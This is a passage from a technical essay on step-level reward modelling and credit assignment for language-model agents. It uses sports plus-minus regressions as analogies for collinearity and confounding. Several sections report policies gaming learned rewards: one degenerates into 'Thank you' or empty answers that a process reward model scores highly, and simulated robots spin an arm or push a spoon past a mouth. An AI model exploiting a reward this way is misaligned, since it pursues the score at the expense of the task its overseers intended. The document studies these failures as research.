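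The minimum finds the right step here because the model already gives that step the highest error probability. If the model had given step 1 an error probability of 0.7, the rule would have attributed the whole failure to step 1. Successful attempts that begin with the same step can correct this. They are labeled "no error", so training lowers the highest error probability in them, which is again that of step 1. The rule therefore still needs a variety of episodes, but it uses them differently.

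### A minimum for training the policy

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the minimum at a later stage, when step scores train the policy. Its reward model learned from human step labels, so it did not lack information about individual steps. Still, when the policy maximized the sum of the step scores, it learned to write the opening passages of planning, which scored well, and stopped solving the problems.

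In a hypothetical solution, two planning steps score 0.9 each, a wrong calculation scores −0.6 and the conclusion scores −0.3. The usual rule credits each step with its own score plus all later scores. The minimum rule gives the worst score to the worst step and every step before it, and zero to every step after it.

| Rule | Plan | Plan | Wrong calculation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores from here on | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
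| Minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The sum encourages the first planning step even though the attempt fails, while the minimum discourages it. The minimum is therefore safer here, but it also penalizes two sound steps because a bad one follows them. Cheng and colleagues implement the minimum by multiplying each score rᵢ by a weight proportional to e^(−rᵢ/T), with the weights adding up to 1, and then summing as usual. As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score.

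With the sum, training collapsed at update 25. With the minimum, it stayed stable for more than 200 updates, but at around update 270 the policy began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model scored such openings highly because it scores each step using only the text up to that point, which does not show whether a solution will follow. Taking the minimum does not penalize stopping early, since adding a step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Adding a second reward based on correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented the failure.

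### Finding the weakest link from outcomes

Jia, Fang and colleagues use a related rule to train the reward model itself, without step labels. They treat the task as multiple-instance learning, where the labels apply to groups (bags) and the goal is to classify the members (instances). For example, a medical slide may be labeled "diseased" with no mark showing which region is diseased. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive.

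Here the bag is a whole attempt, and "positive" means that it contains an error. The instances are openings of the attempt (the question with step 1, then with steps 1 and 2, and so on) rather than single steps. The researchers chose openings because a step that builds correctly on an earlier error is hard to call right or wrong. An opening either contains an error or does not, and if it does, every longer opening does too. The correct labels for the openings in the seating problem are therefore 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the attempt's label is their maximum.

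Training with a maximum, the obvious choice, failed. The last opening is the whole attempt, so a model can predict every label by judging only that one and scoring all shorter openings zero. When Jia, Fang and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems, the average error probability in failed attempts stayed near zero until the final step, then rose sharply. The model's ability to locate errors improved at first, then collapsed as it turned into an ordinary outcome model.

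Their replacement is the softmax-weighted sum. If pₜ is the error probability of the opening that ends at step t, the attempt's predicted error probability is

p̂ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / (e^(p₁/α) + e^(p₂/α) + …)

The temperature α controls how evenly the weight is spread. Near zero, p̂ approaches the maximum, and at high temperatures it approaches the average. Three ways of scoring the seating problem show why this helps:

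| Scores for the four openings | Maximum | p̂ with α = 0.2 | p̂ with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (last one only) | 1 | 0.980 | 0.475 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.993 | 0.731 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (all) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The label is 1, so a higher p̂ is a better fit. The maximum gives all three rows the same p̂. The softmax-weighted sum gives the correct scores a higher p̂ than the lazy ones, as the researchers wanted, but it gives the last row an even higher one. In a failed attempt, marking every opening step as wrong always improves the fit. Only successful attempts with similar openings counteract this, and their effect must be stronger at α = 1, where the false marks raise p̂ from 0.731 to 1, than at α = 0.2, where they barely raise it.

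### What the theorem assumes

Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, only the correct labels minimize the expected loss, except on openings that never occur. They also prove that if the loss of a series of models approaches the minimum, the models' scores approach the correct labels.

One condition is that the temperature is low enough. The other concerns the data. For some fixed number M, any set of error-free openings that occurs at all must satisfy

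(probability of a failed attempt containing one of them) / (probability of a successful attempt containing one of them) ≤ M

M is an upper limit on the odds of failure after a correct opening. If the solver fails 19 times out of 20 after some correct opening, M must be at least 19. If it always fails after that opening, no value of M is large enough, and the outcomes give no evidence that the opening was correct. The researchers call the assumption mild. That seems fair for problems near the solver's level, but much less so for very hard ones.

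Larger values of M and longer attempts both require a lower temperature. The proof's conditions always require α to be below 0.5, and for attempts of up to 20 steps with an M of 10, below about 0.074. The main experiments used α = 1, so the proof does not cover them. The proof also assumes unlimited data, but on tasks where every step must succeed, the number of episodes needed can double with each additional step.

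The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training finds the minimum. If training also adjusts the weights wₜ, an opening that already looks bad gets an extra push, and one that looks much better than the whole attempt can get pushed in the wrong direction. An early mistake about where the error lies then reinforces itself. Jia, Fang and colleagues reduce this effect by treating the weights as constants during each update.

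### Temperature and the test on human labels

The best temperature in practice is a compromise. A very low temperature puts almost all the weight on one opening, so others that contain the same error get hardly any training signal. A high temperature puts too much blame on sound openings of failed attempts. As the temperature rose, the model became worse at locating errors in grade-school problems but better at locating them in olympiad-level problems, where errors are more common.

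Jia, Fang and colleagues trained their reward model without step labels, but they used human step labels to choose α = 1, testing 20 values on problems where humans had marked the first error. With this setting, the model located errors better on average than rival models trained without human step labels.

The cleanest test of the method uses the human-labelled solutions that Lightman and colleagues collected. The researchers gave each solution a single label for whether it contained any error and discarded the error's position. The resulting dataset had 30,000 solutions, half of them flawed. They trained one model on these labels and another on the full step labels, and scored both with F1, which here combines accuracy in locating the first error in flawed solutions with accuracy in finding none in sound ones.

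At α = 0.2, the softmax-weighted sum scored 64.3, close to the model trained on step labels. It beat the other rules tested, including a plain average and learned attention. In a similar test on questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology, it scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a model trained on step labels. The best temperature there was 0.03, so a setting that works on one dataset may not suit another.

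This is good evidence that verdicts on whole episodes can contain most of the information about where errors are. Lightman and colleagues found that step labels worked better than a strict verdict on the whole solution at every dataset size, but part of that gap may have come from how their models used the verdict. However, somebody had to read the steps to produce the verdicts in the new test, and checking only the final answer passes some flawed solutions.

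To test how much this matters, Jia, Fang and colleagues replaced up to 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones but kept the label "correct". The score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. They still list noisy final-answer labels as a limitation, and acknowledge that their method performs worse than reward models trained on human step labels. They have not used it to train a policy, and expect that a policy trained this way would learn to exploit the scores.

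### Multiplying instead of choosing the worst

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose conditional reward modelling, which multiplies probabilities. Let h(t) be the probability that step t ruins the attempt, given that no earlier step has. The attempt succeeds only if it survives every step:

P(success) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to the log-probability of success, and an ordinary training algorithm can use them. In the seating problem, h is 0.2, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4 for the four steps, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 17%. When the model is trained on the "wrong answer" label, step 3 receives 38% of the gradient with respect to the step values, compared with 25% under a plain average.

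However, a product does not determine which steps are to blame. One step with a 17% chance of survival and three perfectly safe steps would give the same product, and the risky step could be any of the four. Zhang, Shan and colleagues therefore also train on the position of the first error, which in their main dataset comes from replays.

They tested how much the positions contribute by using the reward model to choose among several answers to each mathematics problem:

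| Share of error positions used | Correct when choosing among 8 | Correct when choosing among 128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 47.6% |
| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% |

Without any positions, the choice became less accurate as the number of answers grew, and with 128 answers it was less accurate than a majority vote (44.8%). Using a small share of positions recovered much of the lost accuracy. The rule describes a mathematical solution fairly well, but it was not enough on its own in this experiment.

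### When errors can be repaired

Each of these rules encodes an assumption about the task. Many sets of step scores fit the episode comparisons, and the rule, like regularization, selects one of them. The selected scores are only as reliable as the assumption. For example, scoring an episode by its lowest-scoring step suits a proof, where one error invalidates the whole argument.

Taking the minimum of the step scores handles trade-offs badly. In the earlier example, reproducing the bug is worth +2 and rewriting the file is worth −1, so judges prefer an episode with both steps to one with neither 73% of the time. The minimum rule scores the first episode at −1 and the second at 0, so it predicts that judges will prefer the first only 27% of the time. To match the judges' preferences, the reward model would have to give rewriting the file a positive score.

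Repairable mistakes cause a different error. The agent described earlier edits the wrong file but recovers 60% of the time, and the weakest-link rule treats each of those successes as an attempt that contained no errors. If the edit is the only suspicious step, the best-fitting error probability is therefore 40%, which is the failure rate. The reward model has again learned to predict the outcome, as it would from replays, instead of whether the step was wrong.

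Jia, Fang and colleagues discuss this case and suggest scoring only what the solver still relies on. Each conclusion would be a point in a graph, with arrows from the conclusions it rests on, and a claim would be removed when the solver withdraws it. A step would count as a repair if it lowered the graph's error probability and as harmful if it raised it. They have not tested this proposal. It fits reasoning better than action, because a solver can completely withdraw a false equation, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot restore it by admitting the mistake.

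## Can the episodes tell the steps apart?

If steps A and B always occur together, no number of comparisons can show how much credit each deserves. Usually, though, a few episodes contain one step without the other, so a regression can in principle separate their effects. The rarer those episodes are, the more comparisons this takes. Sports analysts have long dealt with data in which such cases are too rare.

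### Steps that nearly always come together

Suppose that step A (reproducing the bug) and step B (rewriting the whole file) each occur in half the episodes. Their correlation ρ is 0 if the agent chooses them independently and 1 if it always does both or neither. In a linear regression on the two steps, correlation multiplies the variance of each estimated reward, which is the square of its standard error, by the variance inflation factor:

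variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The logistic regression in a reward model behaves similarly. The table assumes enough comparisons that each reward would have a standard error of 0.2 if the steps were independent.

| Correlation of A and B | Episodes with only one of them | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of A or B alone | Standard error of A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
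| 0.9 | 5% | 5.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 50 | 1.42 | 0.20 |

When the correlation ρ between steps A and B is 0.99, the estimate for B is positive about one time in four, even though its true value is −1. The estimated sum of the two rewards is slightly more accurate than at lower correlations, because nearly every informative comparison is between an episode with both steps and one with neither. Only the few episodes with just one of the steps help determine how to split that sum. If chance variation in those episodes makes the estimate for A one point too high, the estimate for B will be about one point too low, because the comparisons still pin down the sum. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −ρ, which is −0.99 here.

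More data helps here, unlike when the steps never separate, but offsetting an inflation factor of 50 takes 50 times as many comparisons. A step can also be hard to isolate even if no other single step closely tracks it. With many steps, ρ² in the formula becomes the share of a step's variation that can be predicted from all the other steps together. For example, if an agent finds every file either by searching or by typing its path, and then opens it, the number of files opened always equals the number of searches plus the number of typed paths, although neither count alone determines it.

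The accurate sum is enough as long as the agent keeps doing both steps or neither. But training on step rewards encourages the agent to do more of whichever step scores well and less of the other, which leads it towards episodes with only one of the steps, where the estimates are worst.

### Players who share the ice

The twin brothers Henrik and Daniel Sedin played ice hockey for the Vancouver Canucks and were almost always on the ice together. Macdonald (2012), in *Adjusted Plus-Minus for NHL Players using Ridge Regression*, gives them as an example of a pair whose separate ratings have large errors. The data cover every shift of four seasons, with more than 2.3 million rows for even-strength play alone. Those rows provide a lot of information about the Sedins as a pair, but few of them contain one brother without the other.

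Pavel Datsyuk and Nicklas Lidstrom of the Detroit Red Wings show the mirror-image errors. Datsyuk spent 90% of his power-play time, when the opposing team is short of players through a penalty, alongside Lidstrom. Without a penalty on large estimates, the regression put Datsyuk's attacking contribution on the power play below zero and Lidstrom's near 4.0 goals per 60 minutes. Macdonald considers the first figure implausible for an elite attacker and the second unusually high even for Lidstrom, and thinks their shared ice time is the probable cause. (Ridge regression moves both ratings to more believable values, though that alone does not make them right.)

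Other strange ratings come from too little playing time. In the same regression, Brandon Dubinsky rated among the league's best attackers on the power play, which Macdonald attributes to how little he played there. Basketball has the same problem. *Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win* (Rosenbaum, 2004) rated about 420 players using more than 60,000 observations from each of two seasons. Kevin Garnett came first at 19.3 points per 100 possessions above average, and his estimate was fairly precise. But nine of the top 20 were surprises, and six of those had standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3 points. With a standard error of 5, the true value could easily be 10 points higher or lower.

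Rosenbaum attributes those six ratings mainly to chance and limited playing time, and does not blame collinearity. They still show that a regression can have 60,000 rows and very little information about a particular player. Episode comparisons would likewise contain little information about a rare type of step, even if it occurred independently of all the others.

*Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era* (Jacobs, 2026) is a newer example. Jacobs reconstructed old basketball games by watching recorded broadcasts and noting every substitution. Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen shared more than 90% of their stints for the 1991–92 Chicago Bulls. Even with ridge regression, the 95% interval for Pippen's rating that season runs from −5.8 to +11.0 points per 100 possessions, or from a liability to a superstar. Jacobs also reports a large negative covariance between the two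 players' estimates, so if Jordan's is too high, Pippen's is probably too low.

Supporters of these ratings make an argument similar to the case for totals. Paine (2009), in *Building an Updated Statistical +/- Model for 2009*, concedes that Chris Paul and Peja Stojakovic were a collinear pair in 2007–08 but regards such examples as cherry-picked. Paine argues that, across the whole league, the method reflects what matters in basketball, which is whether a team outscored its opponent. This is a reasonable defence of the ratings as a description of past games, but it is weaker for the uses Macdonald has in mind, such as deciding which players to trade for. A team that acquires one of two inseparable players needs to know what that one is worth. Training a policy that can do A without B requires the same information.

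### What separated the players

Ordinary substitutions help separate the players' contributions, but they sometimes provide little evidence. In Jacobs's data for 1991–92, Chicago's five starters played 1,851 possessions together and outscored opponents by 14.4 points per 100 possessions. One line-up with Pippen but without Jordan outscored opponents by 28.0 points per 100, but it played only 110 possessions, too few to conclude anything about how Pippen did without Jordan.

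Trades and injuries change lineups more. Rosenbaum trusts the surprisingly high ratings of Jeff Foster and Eric Williams partly because of such changes. Foster replaced Brad Miller, an All-Star, and the team finished with the best record in the league. Williams played for two teams. In hockey, Sidney Crosby missed much of two of Macdonald's four seasons through injury, so many rows include his usual teammates but not him.

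Adding seasons brings in more of these changes and more ordinary data. Pooling twelve seasons narrowed Jordan's interval from ±8.44 points to ±3.05, but still left some ratings uncertain. Bill Cartwright, one of Jordan's regular teammates, rated exactly average in 1991–92 but −2.35 in the pooled data. Jacobs also points out that pooling assumes each player stays about equally good from year to year.

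Developers can pool episodes from older and newer versions of an agent in the same way. Pooling suits true step rewards better than advantages, because only advantages change with the agent. It also works only if the versions mix their steps differently within episodes. If one version always does both A and B and another does neither, pooling them creates the same gap that kept the theorem about totals from applying.

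Macdonald also reduced the errors by counting shots instead of goals. There are about ten shots for every goal, and the standard error of Alex Ovechkin's even-strength attacking rating fell from 0.18 to 0.07. The correlation between teammates stays the same, but there is less noise for it to multiply. Counting how many tests an agent's code passes, instead of recording only whether it passes them all, could reduce a reward model's errors in the same way. But a count of passed tests doesn't measure how much each test matters, just as a count of shots doesn't measure how well a player turns shots into goals.

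### Many steps, one result

Steps can be hard to tell apart because they share a result, not only because they occur together. A lucky or unlucky result affects the apparent value of every step in the episode. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, measured this effect using a simulated version of American football.

In their game, the ball starts in midfield, two lines from either end, and each play moves it one line left or right with equal probability. Reaching an end scores a point and sends the ball back to the middle. After 56 plays the team that is ahead wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The rules are simple enough that the true probability of winning can be calculated from any situation. The researchers trained a standard machine-learning model to estimate that probability from the time, the score and the position of the ball,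 labeling all 56 plays of each game with only the game's final result.

Brill and colleagues simulated 4,101 games, as many as in a real dataset covering 16 seasons, which gave 229,656 plays. A model trained on these plays was only as accurate as one trained on about 128,000 plays that each came from a separate game. The effective sample size was therefore 56% of the actual one, equivalent to 2,291 games. The share was 31% with half as many games and 84% with twice as many, so the loss was worst when data were scarce. Brill and colleagues expect a greater loss in real football, which has far more possible situations than the simulation.

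Training on every play was still much better than keeping one play per game, because the additional plays cover more situations. But they shouldn't be treated as independent evidence. When the researchers calculated 90% confidence intervals as if every play were independent, the intervals contained the true probability only 60% of the time. Resampling whole games raised this to 71%, still far below 90%. The estimates were most biased early in the game, when the result was furthest away.

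Reward models trained on a pass or fail label copied to every step have the same problem, because the 64,000 labels from 1,000 episodes of 64 steps are not independent. Episode comparisons avoid part of it because each pair is a single row in the regression, but pairs can share episodes. If an agent passes a task four times and fails it four times, those eight attempts make 16 pairs of a pass with a failure. If one of the passes was a fluke, four of those pairs are misleading.

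### Which steps do agents always combine?

Hockey records show that Datsyuk spent 90% of his power-play time with Lidstrom. A search found no similar figures for how often particular steps of coding agents or reasoning models occur together. The size of the collinearity problem in real reward models is therefore unknown, and the sports results show only how serious it would be at a given level of overlap.

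Some steps are likely to occur in the same episodes. An agent has to find a file before it can edit it. Every finished attempt also ends with a submission, so comparing two finished attempts gives no information about the reward for submitting. Other steps occur together only out of habit, and an agent that samples its steps at random will sometimes take one without the other. On tasks far beyond the agent's ability, though, varied steps are not enough, because there may be no successful attempt to compare with a failure. *InT* reports that on a set of olympiad-level problems, more than 80% of the groups of attempts at the start of training contained no success.

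Because a reward model scores steps from their text, two steps can also be nearly collinear in its internal features without ever being the same two commands. Small errors in those features could then matter a great deal, since the features barely differ. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related case, in which the learner cannot see the true situation and calculates each episode's features from an imperfect estimate of it.

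If every episode contains both step A and step B or neither, replacing the sum of step scores with a product or minimum does not help tell them apart, because swapping their scores still changes no prediction. The regret formula has a similar weakness because it also adds up one number per step. Human labels for individual steps avoid the problem.

### Episodes that branch

Restarting an agent partway through an attempt produces a second episode with the same opening as the first. The shared steps cancel out of the comparison. If two 64-step episodes share their first 60 steps, only the last four steps of each can explain why one was preferred.

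Whether a comparison can separate the rewards of A and B depends on where the episodes branch. If the agent nearly always rewrites the file (B) after reproducing the bug (A), branching before A again yields one episode with both steps and one with neither, so comparing them gives only the sum of the two rewards. Branching after A can yield one episode with both steps and one with A alone. Judges prefer the episode with both only 27% of the time, so B must be worth −1. But the agent will rarely leave out B on its own, even over many attempts.

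The experiments in *InT* show how rarely that can happen. The researchers took 334 competition problems that a small language model had failed 128 times each. The model compared a failed attempt with a reference solution, found the first wrong step and wrote a replacement for that step alone. It then continued from three different points, with 32 attempts each:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
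|---|---|
| After the original wrong step | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 31 |
| After the replacement step | 80 |

Letting the model retry the step made almost no difference, because it usually went wrong again. The wrong step therefore did hardly any harm as measured by advantage, since the model would have done about as badly without it. It did a lot of harm compared with a good step, but only the replacement showed this. The reported success rates, 0.07% after the wrong step and 1.56% after the replacement, also support this, although the first is too low to be consistent with solving 29 problems in 32 attempts each.

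The replacement may also have done more than remove an error, because the model could see the reference solution when writing it. The researchers discarded replacements that revealed the final answer, but the others could still contain useful hints. Without the reference solution, the model's replacements led to success on only 47 problems. The method takes much less compute than replaying from every step, because it changes only one step per failed attempt.

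In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) have an agent review its own attempt and identify the turn where it began to go wrong, called the pivot. The agent then starts again from the pivot with written advice from its review. Training ignores the part before the pivot, on the grounds that behaviour shared by both attempts cannot show which was better. This way of assigning credit contributed little by itself. In the text game ALFWorld, removing it lowered the average reward from 0.928 to 0.914. Ordinary GRPO scored 0.720.

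To check the pivots, Shi and colleagues labelled 100 failed attempts in the game using human judgment and a language model. After 400 training updates, a 7-billion-parameter agent placed the pivot within one turn of the label 76% of the time. Retries succeeded 85% of the time from a correct pivot and 43% from a wrong one. The researchers conclude that finding the right turn causes the retry to succeed. That is plausible, but mistakes that are easy to find may also be easy to fix, which would produce the same gap.

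A pivot placed too late also hides the error from training, because the mistake then lies in the opening that both attempts share, which receives no blame. Even a correct pivot does not isolate one step, because the advice can change everything the agent does afterwards. Some failures have no single step at fault. One agent looking for a keychain spent 25 steps going back to places it had already searched, without making an invalid move. Its review put the pivot at the beginning, and the retry finished the task in eight steps. The two attempts had no steps in common, so comparing them could show that the second strategy was better but not which of its steps deserved the credit.

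### New surroundings, shorter segments and chosen pairs

Observing the agent in a second environment can also help tell the steps apart. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers two environments in which the same features earn the same rewards. Comparisons within one environment can only reveal something about combinations of features on which two possible episodes differ. If the second environment allows differences that the first does not, some reward models that fit every comparison in the first will fail in the second. For example, a project that forbids rewriting files would supply episodes with A alone. This depends on the rewards being the same in both environments, which may not hold, since a habit that wastes reviewers' time in one project may be harmless in another.

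Cutting episodes into segments separates steps that are far apart. If the agent reproduces the bug at step 3 and rewrites the file at step 20, no ten-step segment contains both. But neighbouring steps stay together, and tests run at the end of an episode cannot show which of two segments was better. A human or a language model has to compare the segments, and their judgments may follow regret instead of summed reward.

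Yu's method compares episodes from a given step onwards, so it also leaves the earlier steps out of each judgment, but it provides less information about the ends of long episodes. A step can be compared only if at least one other episode is still running at that point. With four episodes and a 20% chance that each of the others lasts as long, a comparison is possible 49% of the time, and Yu proves that the influence of late steps on training shrinks accordingly.

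Choosing pairs carefully can greatly reduce the number of judgments needed. In the earlier case where A and B have a correlation of 0.99, about 25 of 10,000 stored episodes contain A alone. If judges make 100 comparisons between those episodes and episodes with both steps, the estimate for B has a standard error of about 0.23. Reaching the same precision with randomly chosen pairs would take about 13,000 comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) suggests automating the choice with active learning, which selects the comparisons the model would learn most from.

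The calculation assumes that the episodes are otherwise alike, but the 25 unusual ones may differ in other ways. If the agent leaves the file alone only when it has already found a one-line fix, a reward model trained on the chosen comparisons will attribute the effect of not having such a fix to the rewrite.

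## Are steps blamed for the circumstances they occur in?

If a step tends to occur in bad situations that the reward model cannot recognise, the step's reward will be too low because it includes the effect of those situations. This context confounding is harder to notice than collinearity, which makes step rewards uncertain but also produces large standard errors. With confounding, more comparisons make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

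### A repair that takes the blame for an error

Suppose an error lowers an episode's return by 3 and repairing it raises the return by 2. The reward model can detect repairs but not errors, perhaps because the error is a misreading of the task that looks like any other line of reasoning. In the training episodes, every error is repaired, and repairs occur only after errors. Episodes with a repair then have a return of −3 + 2 = −1, and all others have a return of 0. The repair is the only difference the model can detect, so it assigns the repair a reward of −1.

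Now suppose that 20% of the episodes without a repair also contain an error. Their average return falls to −0.6, which leaves a gap of −0.4. The repair still looks harmful. In general,

learned reward = true reward + (value of the hidden factor) × (its frequency with the step − its frequency without the step)

In the two cases, the repair's reward is 2 − 3 × (100% − 0%) = −1 and 2 − 3 × (100% − 20%) = −0.4. Statisticians call the added term omitted-variable bias. The formula is exact for linear regression with one visible step, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the second case gives a similar −0.44. Here the repair gets a positive reward only if errors are less than 67 percentage points more common with it than without it. The bias can also raise a step's reward. If an agent writes a cheerful summary only after its tests pass, cheerful summaries will look valuable.

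In the first case the reward model gets every total in its data right, but an agent trained on its reward of −1 for repairs will learn to leave errors unrepaired. The model gives those new episodes a return of 0, while their true return is −3. The regret formula does not help, because two complete attempts at the same task differ by the same amount in regret as in return. The minimum rule may do more harm than the sum, since it puts all the blame for a failed attempt on the repair if the repair looks like the worst step. Restarting the agent just before the repair and again just after it does help. The error has already happened in both cases, so the difference in results reflects the repair alone, even if nobody has noticed the error.

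### Shifts that start near a team's own goal

Hockey analysts encountered this problem with face-offs, in which two players contest the puck to restart play. Coaches send out defensive specialists for face-offs near their own goal and star attackers for those near the opposing goal. In *Wild West*, Campbell (2022) counted 63 players who had fewer than 35% of their zone starts at the attacking end early in that season. Each player's team took no more than half of the shot attempts while that player was on the ice.

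Either the difficult starts lowered these players' figures, or coaches gave those starts to weaker players. Comparing the same player's results after different starts holds ability fixed. *Zone Start Adjusted Corsi* (Driving Play, 2011) made this comparison for Manny Malhotra, a defensive specialist. His team attempted 48.9 more shots per 60 minutes than its opponents after starts near the opposing goal, and 31.2 fewer after starts near its own. Malhotra played 179 minutes after starts near his own team's goal and only 55 after starts near the opposing goal. The article's correction subtracts what an average player would have achieved with the same mix of starts.

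Macdonald makes the correction within the regression by adding two variables that record whether a shift began with a face-off at the attacking or the defending end. Their coefficients estimate what such a start is worth in goals per 60 minutes, so the players' ratings no longer have to account for it. Evolving-Hockey (2019) adds variables for the score, home ice and games on consecutive days. In its data for 2017–18, a team leading by three goals attempts about 9 fewer shots per 60 minutes than a tied team. That is more than the 6.9 extra attempts the same regression credits to the forward Mathieu Perreault, so without the score variable, a player who often comes on to protect a big lead could look much worse than he is.

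The effect is much smaller when measured in goals than in shot attempts. Hockey Graphs' *A new way to measure deployment expected faceoff goal differential* (2015) found that winning a face-off at the attacking end adds less than 0.02 goals over the next 45 seconds, partly because the first shots after a face-off are often rushed. Over the 2011–12 season, starts and face-off results were worth +3.4 goals to Henrik Sedin and −3.1 to his Vancouver teammate Malhotra, both among the most extreme figures in six seasons. A reader commented that Sedin's team had outscored its opponents by 25 with him on the ice, so the correction would still leave him at about +22.

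### Play after the result is settled

In basketball, substitutes often play the last minutes of a game that one team has already won. Adjusted plus-minus counts those minutes like any others. *Estimating an NBA player's impact on his team's chances of winning* (Deshpande and Jensen, 2016) compares two five-point swings. The home team's chance of winning drops from 72% to 56% if its lead falls from 5 points to 0 just before half-time, but stays at 100% if its lead falls from 30 points to 25 in the last minute.

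They therefore replace points with the change in the chance of winning. They estimate that chance for every lead at every second from seven earlier seasons, pooling games within three seconds and two points of each other. They also add imaginary wins and losses so that rare situations don't produce absurd estimates. For example, only one home team had trailed by 18 after five minutes, and it won, so the raw win rate in that situation was 100%. They then regress the change during each of 35,799 shifts from the 2013–14 season on the ten players on the court, with a term for each team and a prior that pulls the estimates towards zero.

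Few players changed their team's chance of winning by more than one percentage point per shift. Dirk Nowitzki came first on a score that divides a player's estimated effect by its uncertainty. Kevin Durant, that season's most valuable player, was almost indistinguishable from LeBron James. The ratings are very uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for the rank of Nowitzki's effect runs from 1st to 158th.

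DeAndre Liggins's season illustrates the purpose of the change of measure. He played only 84 seconds, when his team already had a 96.7% chance of winning, and made one shot and took one rebound. A popular efficiency rating gave him 129, compared with 15 for the average player. Deshpande and Jensen's new score for him was close to zero, which they count as a success for their method. However, the prior would have kept his score near zero after 84 seconds of any game.

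The scores correlate only weakly from one season to the next, at 0.24, compared with 0.75 for the efficiency rating. Over consecutive three-season periods the correlation rises to 0.45. Deshpande and Jensen accept this because they want to measure what players contributed in the situations that arose, and they warn against using the scores for forecasts. (Stability does not prove that a rating is fair, either. If a coach uses a player the same way every year, the bias repeats too.)

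The same change of measure is possible for agents, because return decomposition and advantages also credit a step with how much it changes the expected result. If an agent writes an apology at the end of every hopeless attempt, a regression on step counts would give the apology a large negative reward. Scoring the apology by how much it changes the probability of success would give it a reward near zero, because the attempt had already failed.

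### Controls that remove real credit

Coaches choose when a player appears, and they know things that aren't in the data. Deshpande and Jensen admit a slight bias against players who come on to defend and go off when their team attacks. Late in a close game, scoring a point changes the chance of winning much more than a second passing without one, so these players are rarely in the game for the large changes. Recording which team has the ball would help, but the game records were too unreliable for that. The same problem arises when doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, or when an agent opens the debugger only when it is stuck.

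Adding a variable for every circumstance is the obvious remedy, but these variables can also absorb differences in ability. Japers' Rink's *Knowing what we don't know about zone starts* (2019) notes that good attackers get more starts at the attacking end, so their talent influences both their starts and their scoring. The reader who commented on Sedin's figures similarly objected that Hockey Graphs' estimate of what follows a face-off win at the attacking end comes disproportionately from stars' shifts, so subtracting it also removes some of their talent. The article's author replied that players without specialised roles contest most face-offs. Macdonald's regression is less vulnerable to this objection because it estimates the effects of players and starts together, so its estimate of a start's value comes largely from comparing the same players' results after starts in different places.

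A control can also remove something the player caused. Hockey Graphs treats the result of a face-off as a circumstance. That is reasonable for the four skaters who don't take the face-off, but for the one who does, the correction subtracts a benefit he produced himself. David Steckel's starts in 2009–10 were clearly harder than average by location alone, but easier than average once the calculation included face-off results. The correction would therefore lower his rating partly because he won face-offs.

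The same can happen to an agent's steps. Suppose reproducing a bug raises the chance of finding its cause from 40% to 80%, and finding the cause is worth 3. Reproducing the bug is then worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If the regression also includes a variable for having found the cause, it assigns the full 3 to that variable and 0 to reproducing the bug. The 0 is correct as a step reward, because the credit appears elsewhere in the total, but it underestimates what reproducing the bug achieved by 1.2.

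To estimate a step's effect, statisticians usually advise controlling for what was settled before the step, but not for what followed from it. In an episode, though, the situation after one step is the situation before the next. Suppose reproducing a bug helps find its cause, and an edit follows. We should control for whether the cause was found when estimating the effect of the edit, but not when estimating the effect of reproducing the bug. A single regression on whole episodes can't do both. Advantages avoid this conflict by comparing each step with its own starting point.

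### Robots that learned the wrong cause

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in reward models. In its simulated tasks, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target (Reacher), a robot feeds a person with a spoon (Feeding), and a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching). The researchers replaced anywhere from none to all of a well-trained robot's actions with random ones, which produced 324 episodes of very different quality. They used the true reward to label which episode was better in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They then trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a new policy.

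| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each policy trained on the learned reward scored very well on it, so the policy training was not at fault. In Reacher, the learned reward gave the policy trained on it an average return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. Their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6, respectively. The learned reward also ranked the worse policy higher in the other two tasks.

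In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun because the reward model gave joint speed a small positive value. Faster joints had coincided with slightly higher rewards in the training episodes. The policy spun the arm far faster than in those episodes, until this small error outweighed everything else in the learned reward. In Feeding, the spoon approached the face from the front in nearly every training episode. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

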